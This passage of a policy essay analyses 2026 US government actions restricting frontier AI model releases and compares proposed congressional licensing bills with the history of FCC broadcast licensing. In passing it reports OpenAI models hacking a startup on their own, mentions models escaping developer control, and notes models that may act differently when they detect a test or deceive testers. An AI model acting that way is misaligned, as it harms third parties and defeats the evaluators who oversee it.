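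Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked for the records in August and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them. On October 30 the government withheld everything it had found, 30 records totaling 60 pages.

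The government had to list the records it withheld, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list. One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28, dated June 25 to September 17, are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access. The remaining record is a May draft of the executive order, which the government identified as its record of the framework's legal authority.

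There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published threshold could show foreign governments which hacking abilities most worry American officials, and customer lists are commercially sensitive. Those reasons do not obviously justify withholding how long a review takes, who makes the final decision or how a company can object. The government still maintained that it could not separate and release any part of the seven pages.

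The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, has public deadlines. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what the standards will require.

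The commitments are voluntary. Auditors could still help a developer by creating a record of its safety work that officials do not control. That record would make a false claim of danger easier to refute. But the companies will hire the auditors, which brings back the risk of capture that comes with private certifiers.

### The government as a customer

The government had already used its purchasing power against Anthropic. The company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. This led to Anthropic's public refusal in February and the government-wide ban that Judge Rita Lin later struck down.

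According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Hegseth signed the surviving designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on March 3, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended on September 2, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. Press Rundown reported that Anthropic was considering further review.

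A government refusal to buy from Anthropic can cost the company a great deal, even if contractors can still do unrelated business with it. Judges are also much more reluctant to second-guess such a refusal than a ban on sales to others.

A second purchasing rule comes from Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful on factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and its developer may not deliberately build in ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Developers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. If an agency cancels a contract because the model breaks these rules, the developer may have to pay to replace it.

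The neutrality principle formally applies to models that lean left or right, but the order's example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the left. The order does not restrict sales to private customers. The Center for American Progress worries that the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, but it offers no evidence that anyone has done so.

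### Who decided, and on what basis

| Action in 2026 | Who decided | Legal authority | Published standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lutnick | Export-control law | None for AI models | A customer sued, then dropped the case |
| Their return | Lutnick | The same | None | None in the letter |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | None claimed | None | No order to appeal |
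| August framework | The NSA director decides which models it covers | Executive order | Secret | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| White House Accord | The companies, by signing | None needed | Due January 31, 2027 | No order to appeal |
| Pentagon's surviving designation | Hegseth | 2018 supply chain law | The law's definition of a risk | D.C. Circuit, which ruled for the Pentagon |

Of the six actions, only the Pentagon's has both a published standard and a ruling on appeal. It was also the only one that used a law for roughly the purpose it was written for.

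### Emergency or leverage?

On one reading, officials faced a real danger and used the tools they had. Two weeks after the recall, they limited a comparable model from OpenAI, a company they had no public quarrel with. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that they had not singled Anthropic out. The controls lasted only eighteen days, and the promises that ended them concerned security. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it.

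On the other reading, officials used a minor flaw to hurt a company they disliked. Trump and Hegseth had tried to cut Anthropic off from government business in February, and Lin found that they did so in retaliation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that Commerce had not explained why it acted against Anthropic alone. The official explanations also varied. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports one official's view that the model had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own defenses, a condition Anthropic could not meet by fixing its safeguards.

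Some of the most suspicious-looking facts don't favor either reading. Commerce regularly sends private letters of this kind to chip companies, so the secrecy was normal. The order's extraordinary breadth suggests, as Transformer argues, that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone, but they would have wanted that whether they feared the model or were angry with its maker.

Better evidence exists or could exist, and in June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick asking for much of it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

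| Evidence | What would suggest an emergency | What would suggest leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of other companies' models | Fable 5 gave attackers something its rivals did not | Officials tested only Fable 5, or ignored similar results |
| First contacts with Anthropic | A specific warning and a chance to fix the problem | No usable details before the order |
| Internal messages about the June 12 letter | Discussion of the flaw and its consequences | Discussion of Anthropic's politics or its Pentagon dispute |
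| The next similar flaw in a rival's model | The same response | A quiet phone call |
| The lists of approved early customers | Approvals that follow security needs | Approvals that follow political ties |

The third row would probably settle the question, since the memorandum complaining about Anthropic's conduct in the press was important evidence in the Pentagon case, but no such document about the recall is public. On present evidence, a security fear explains more of what happened in June than revenge does, mainly because of GPT-5.6. Both motives may have played a part, since officials might have restricted any model this capable but given a company they liked more than ninety minutes.

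### How well the broadcast record fits

The June recall looks most like the FCC's order to ABC. Both companies had angered the president, and in both cases officials gave a neutral explanation and used a power in an unusual way. But ABC stayed on the air, while Anthropic lost its product on the evening of the recall. To revoke a station's license mid-term, the FCC would have had to issue an order to show cause, give the station at least thirty days and prove its case. If Fable 5 really was dangerous, acting quickly was reasonable, but the danger does less to justify the lack of a hearing afterward.

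The recall also began with a private report from another company, Amazon, which competes with Anthropic but also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. In a contested license case, the FCC's rules on ex parte contacts would normally have required a rival's report to go on the record, where the license holder could answer it. Anthropic instead had to work out what the government had seen.

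The request to OpenAI closely resembles Richard Wiley's push for the family viewing policy, a change he doubted he could order the networks to make. Wiley wanted different programs, though, while the White House wanted time to test a model's hacking ability. The thirteen-day delay was also short compared with those in broadcasting. At the invented figure of $100 million a month used earlier, it would have cost OpenAI about $43 million. Avoiding that loss would have been worth granting officials a small unrelated favor, but nobody has shown that they asked for one.

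Anthropic's promises in June and Skydance's promises about CBS were both made while the companies were waiting for permission. Anthropic's concerned security, the government's stated reason for acting, whereas Skydance offered changes to its news coverage that the FCC could not lawfully have demanded. The FCC's process was more open, because Skydance's letter was in the public docket, while the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments to the government remain undisclosed.

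The FCC's vague public interest standard is a poorer match for the August framework, because the NSA's classified tests may be quite exact, which would leave officials less freedom than the FCC had in its comparative hearings. But a losing applicant for a television channel could read the commission's opinion and compare its treatment with the winner's, which a developer can't do under a secret threshold, even a precise one.

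The Pentagon dispute has no good parallel in broadcasting, because the FCC regulates stations but is not a major customer of theirs. An AI developer can win its case over a release and still lose the government's business, and an official who wants to punish it can either block a release or withdraw that business, whichever is harder to challenge.

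## Licensing proposals tested against the broadcast record

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, no statute set a standard for that kind of decision or gave Anthropic a hearing. By early December 2026, several proposals in Congress would have created a law to govern such decisions. Each relies on a Cabinet department rather than an independent commission, and the president could dismiss Cabinet secretaries at will even before *Trump v. Slaughter*. Any protection against partisan leverage therefore has to come from deadlines, burdens of proof and judges.

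### Five proposals

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since released a revision without Obernolte. It sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The procedure described here for stopping a model comes from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and the revision may differ on some points.

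The July text covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must let a licensed private organization assess their safety measures. No developer needs approval before releasing a model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July text, describes it as "a visibility bill at heart" with a big stick attached, namely the commerce secretary's power to halt a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

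Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of these proposals that amounts to a full licensing system, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most other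 provisions would take eighteen months to do so.

Members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July, after OpenAI's models hacked the startup Hugging Face on their own. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) adds that officials could restrict a model instead.

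Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge.

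The table compares the proposals on the safeguards that mattered in broadcasting. A dash marks a point that published accounts of a bill do not cover.

| | FRONTIER (July text) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) | AI Kill Switch | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Who tests | Private organizations that Commerce licenses | Private organizations | Government staff inside companies | – | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
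| Approval before release | No | Yes | Models must meet federal standards | – | No |
| Who can stop a model | The secretary | Commerce | The secretary | Homeland Security | A federal judge |
| Standard | Present or impending risk of a listed catastrophe | – | Federal safety standards | Capable of "catastrophic harm" | Imminent risk of a listed catastrophe |
| Deadlines | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | – | – | – | Evaluators report an imminent danger within 72 hours |
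| Who must prove the case | Commerce | – | – | – | Commerce |
| Court review | After a final order, with deference | – | Sponsors promise due process | – | Before any block, without deference |
| Published reasons | Final orders, with redactions | – | – | – | – |
| Protection against political direction | Closes other routes, even to the president | – | – | – | The judge decides |
| Stronger state laws | Overrides some (the revision does not) | Stand | Stand | – | Overrides some |

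The Kill Switch Act has the loosest standard in the table. A model capable of great harm can still be safe to sell if its safeguards work, so the standard could cover every frontier model. An official could then choose which company to shut down, much as the FCC could choose which owner had failed to serve the public interest.

Schiff's approval requirement most needs a deadline, because it would let officials use delay as they can in merger reviews.

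A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would instead have the Department of Energy run the tests, and developers could not release an advanced system until it met the bill's safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That month Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was also preparing a kill switch bill, but senators said that none of the AI bills then in the Senate was advancing (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Any bill that does not pass by the end of this Congress, in early January, will have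 to be reintroduced.

### Forty-five days without a judge

The July FRONTIER text has the most detailed procedure. The secretary can start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the secretary must explain why in writing. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing. At the hearing the secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, and must decide within 30 days of the request. To keep the restriction beyond 45 days, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time.

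Anthropic would have been much better off in June under these rules, because it would have received the government's reasons and evidence, and the government would have had the burden of proof. Standard General, whose bid for Tegna collapsed while it waited for an FCC hearing, would also have wanted a hearing with an end date. But Lutnick lifted the June controls after eighteen days, so under these rules he could still have lifted them before he had to decide anything.

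A hostile secretary could exploit the provisional order, because no court may review it until a final order exists, and no court ever will if the secretary lets it lapse. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. ABC's complaint fits that exception badly, because it accused officials of using a lawful power for a forbidden reason. A judge might hear such a claim anyway, since courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims entirely. At the hypothetical $100 million a month used in earlier examples, 45 days off the market would cost the developer $150 million. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but the company's next model would present new facts.

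The bill also defines imminent risk loosely. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, and an imminent one as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Taken literally, this means a risk is imminent if it exists today, even if the disaster is years away. A judge could insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but Congress could fix the wording more easily.

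The secretary's experts have little power to block a decision. The secretary appoints the under secretary for AI security and must consult them, but may ignore their advice. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the secretary has published methods for making one, so a secretary who wanted to avoid assessments would publish none. Congress could reverse that incentive by allowing final orders only under published methods, except when no method covers the danger.

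The bill's best protection against political direction is a clause that makes this procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. If the clause had been law in June, it might have stopped Lutnick from using export controls. But it applies only when officials act on that ground. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his letter, and a later secretary could do the same. The clause would do even less about a request made by phone, because officials don't need to enforce a request that a company has already granted.

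### Requiring a judge's order first

Anthropic's draft would prevent unreviewed orders by giving the decision to a court. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Commerce would have to make a detailed case of its own, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Under the draft, the government would probably have lost in June on the public evidence, because an exploit that weaker models could also write falls far short of a billion-dollar attack.

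The same rule would be dangerous if the government were right that a model was harmful. Anthropic's draft requires no approval before release, so the model could stay on sale while officials prepared a petition. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day, but only if the government has its evidence ready, and it might not if officials had learned of the danger that morning.

Safety advocates object to other parts of the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the judge must weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model on sale. The threshold partly addresses his concern, because by the time a judge weighs these harms, the judge has already found a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. But a developer could still argue that its lost sales outweigh the risk, and one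 more clause would prevent that.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators who certify themselves and need no license will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The labs may pay them as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but that condition is weak because a lab can hire a different evaluator the next year.

Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted, and sees Anthropic's business interests winning out over its safety concerns. Both can be true, since the requirement to go to a judge would protect any developer from a spiteful secretary, but the draft would also stop Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and would override many state laws on frontier AI. Those provisions would protect developers from honest regulation too,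 and the FCC's treatment of its critics does not justify them. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the wording on state laws.

### Dividing the power differently

Congress could combine these approaches by separating the people who test a model from the person who decides. The SAFE AI draft has government testers and a secretary who can block a model, but this separation does little if the secretary can quietly ignore the testers. FCC commissioners could overrule their hearing examiners, as they did over Miami's Channel 10. A stronger rule would require the testers to publish a finding before the secretary acted, and a judge to approve any departure from it, whether to allow a model or to block it.

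Outside auditors create a similar problem indirectly. Under the July FRONTIER text, Commerce licenses the auditors and must revoke a license if, for example, new technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete. In AI that could happen every year, so an official could threaten the auditor instead of the developer, much as Rhode Island's commission pressed a book wholesaler instead of the publishers. Anthropic's self-certified auditors would not face that threat, but they would depend on the labs. Congress could reduce dependence on both officials and labs by assigning auditors by lot and paying them from a fund that every large developer contributes to.

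The law could also divide approval among several bodies, but the results would depend heavily on the voting rule. In the hypothetical example below, each body independently has a 10 percent chance of blocking a safe model for political reasons and a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous one.

| Rule | Safe model blocked | Dangerous model released |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% |
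| All three must approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any one can approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A majority rule reduces both errors, but only if the bodies are independent. Three federal agencies that answer to the same president may all yield to the same White House pressure, which would bring the chance of a political block back toward 10 percent. States are more independent of the White House, but if any one state can stop a model, the system resembles the second row, and governors of either party would gain a way to punish developers.

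Secrecy is sometimes necessary, because a full explanation of why a model is dangerous could teach people how to misuse it. The July FRONTIER text offers a sensible compromise for Congress, whose committees would receive a copy of every order within three days, unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex if necessary. The secretary would also publish final orders, with redactions and a justification for each. But provisional orders, which no judge can review, would stay unpublished. Publishing even a one-page summary of each would let outsiders notice if the orders all went to companies that had criticized the president.

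Automatic expiry makes officials justify a restriction again instead of waiting for the developer to challenge it. But with unlimited ninety-day renewals, a developer could spend years defending itself against one finding after another, as early radio stations did under their three-month licenses. Congress could let the secretary issue the first order alone but require a judge's approval to renew it and a full trial to extend it beyond a year.

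### One model under two systems

Suppose a company's chief executive attacks the president in a television interview, and a week later the company submits a new model that is in fact safe. As in the earlier example, the model will earn an extra $100 million a month for eight months.

The discretionary system in this example borrows several features from the government's practice in 2026, including a secret threshold. The rule-bound system combines limits suggested in earlier sections: automatic approval after sixty days for a model that passes published tests, and a forty-day deadline for a judge to rule on a refusal. A judge also has five days to settle any dispute over the testers' access, and an emergency recall lasts seven days unless a judge extends it.

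| Step | Can an official delay or bargain in the discretionary system? | Can an official delay or bargain in the rule-bound system? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the law covers the model | Yes, the test is secret | No, the threshold is public |
| Accept the application as complete | Yes, by asking more questions | Yes, by claiming that access doesn't work |
| Choose the tests | Yes | Yes, by writing unfair questions |
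| Judge the results | Yes, by weighing them together | No, each test has a pass mark |
| Approve the first customers | Yes | No such step |
| Collect other agencies' consent | Yes | No such step |
| Settle conditions | Yes, on any subject | No, the law lists the remedies |
| Set a date for the decision | Yes, there is no deadline | No, approval is automatic |
| Recall the model after release | Yes, at any time | Yes, for seven days |
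| **Total** | **9** | **3** |

The totals depend on how finely one divides the steps, so the possible delay is a better measure. In the rule-bound system, an official who used all three openings could delay the company by at most 52 days (5 + 40 + 7) beyond the normal review, which would cost it about $173 million. In the discretionary system, the official could wait out all eight months and cost it the full $800 million. The company would therefore have much less reason under the rule-bound system to apologize or to change how its model answers questions about the president. The official would also have to defend each move to a judge, while the discretionary system might leave no record.

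The rules work less well against favoritism. If the chief executive had praised the president, a friendly official could write easy questions or decline to recall a faulty model, and the company would not complain. In broadcasting, a church and two local civil rights leaders had to challenge the FCC's lenient treatment of WLBT. An AI law would need a similar role for outsiders, such as a right for independent researchers to see the questions afterward and report unequal treatment.

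The rules would also have a drawback if the model were dangerous in a way that no published test covered. Officials in the discretionary system could refuse to license it. In the rule-bound system they could recall it for a week, but if they needed a month to assemble their evidence, the model would go back on sale for three weeks. Congress could shorten that gap by letting a judge extend the recall on preliminary evidence, though each extension would also let a hostile official keep a model off sale for longer.

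### Accountability and speed

Some critics argue that rules like these take decisions away from elected officials and make it easier for regulated companies to capture the regulator. The critics are right that elected officials should decide how much risk the public accepts, but officials can do that in a published standard that applies to every company. They do not need to decide which company gets extra questions.

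Capture can also come through the standard. The July FRONTIER text lets Commerce raise the computing and spending thresholds, which would exempt companies, but not lower them. Developers would therefore have reason to lobby for higher thresholds, and if cheap models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report annually on whether the auditors are independent of the industry. It could extend this useful check to the thresholds.

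The SAFE AI draft carries a different risk of capture, because its evaluators would work every day inside the companies they test. They would have far better access than outsiders, but they would also be more likely to befriend employees and receive job offers. Congress could require them to rotate between companies every year or two.

Due process need not delay action against a dangerous model, although some think it is too slow, because in an emergency officials can act first and prove their case afterward. A FRONTIER order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and the later hearing would not delay the shutdown. Each day of violation could cost up to $10 million, three times what the model in the example earns, and a willful violation could mean ten years in prison.

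The objection about speed is stronger when the evidence builds slowly. Officials may have several weak signs that a model deceives its testers, none of them enough to satisfy a judge. Any burden of proof will sometimes let a deceptive model through. Congress could lower the burden for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, since nobody can recall weights once they are published.

### Are drugs and nuclear plants a better comparison?

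Many advocates of licensing would object that broadcasting is the wrong history to study. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes treating AI as the government treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Federal agencies would publish hazard levels for AI, modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear categories and on biosafety levels for laboratories, and each higher level would require stronger protections. Examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

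Aircraft, reactors and drugs are a better comparison than broadcasting for deciding whether to regulate frontier AI. Unlike a television program that offends the president, they can kill people who never chose the risk, and so might a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Their regulators also ask a narrower question than the FCC does, since judging a reactor's cooling system doesn't involve judging political speech. If an AI law confined officials to questions like that, most of the abuses in broadcasting would have no obvious counterpart.

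But politics can still influence technical licensing when the product is controversial. Administrations of both parties interfered with the licensing of the morning-after pill, even though the FDA had clinical data. In 2009 a federal judge in New York, Edward Korman, found that the FDA had delayed wider access to the pill under political pressure during George W. Bush's presidency. In 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled the FDA when it wanted to let girls of any age buy a version of the pill without a prescription. Korman struck down her decision in 2013, calling it politically motivated and scientifically unjustified.

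AI would be more exposed to political pressure than the pill, because models answer questions about politicians and their developers' chief executives give interviews about the president. The tests for AI are also much newer. Engineers know a lot about how reactors fail, while evaluators still argue about whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Where experts disagree, an official has more freedom to choose the answer that suits the White House. The drug and nuclear comparisons therefore support using hazard levels and resident examiners, and broadcasting remains useful for predicting how officials will make the judgments still left to them.

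The broadcast record has its own limits as evidence. Historians wrote about Channel 10 and WLBT because they were scandals, and nobody has counted how many of the FCC's thousands of ordinary decisions were fair. Courts could also take decades to correct a mistake in broadcast licensing because the disputed channel still existed. But an AI model may be worth little within a year, and a serious safety failure might be impossible to correct.

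### The case against licensing at all

Someone could accept every one of these reforms and still oppose licensing. Broadcasters were protected by a ban on censorship, a right of appeal and the First Amendment, and presidents of both parties still pressed them, often with success. In the example, the rule-bound system would reduce the cost of defying an official to $173 million, but that is still far more than the $16 million Paramount paid to settle with the president while it waited for the FCC. Many companies would give in to threats of much less than the maximum loss, and no court would hear about it. Future officials could also loosen the rules, and they would find it harder to abuse a power that Congress never created.

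Licensing may also do little for safety. American officials can stop American companies, but in June the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model six months after officials refuse a license, the refusal has delayed access by six months. Congress could instead require testing, incident reports and secure storage of weights, and make developers pay for the harm their models do, without letting any official refuse a license.

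Six months can still help a great deal if software companies use the time to repair the flaws that a model can exploit. Liability alone would not be enough for the worst cases. A company worth $500 billion that caused a $5 trillion disaster could pay at most a tenth of the damage, so it would have too little reason to be careful. The SAFE AI draft combines liability with a power to block for much the same reason that the government inspects reactors rather than relying on lawsuits after a meltdown.

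Opponents of licensing also have to consider that, without a law, officials would keep the powers they used in 2026. A licensing law could reduce those powers, but only if it closed off the other ways officials can act against developers, as the July FRONTIER text is meant to do. Without such a clause, the law would give an official who disliked a developer one more way to hurt it.
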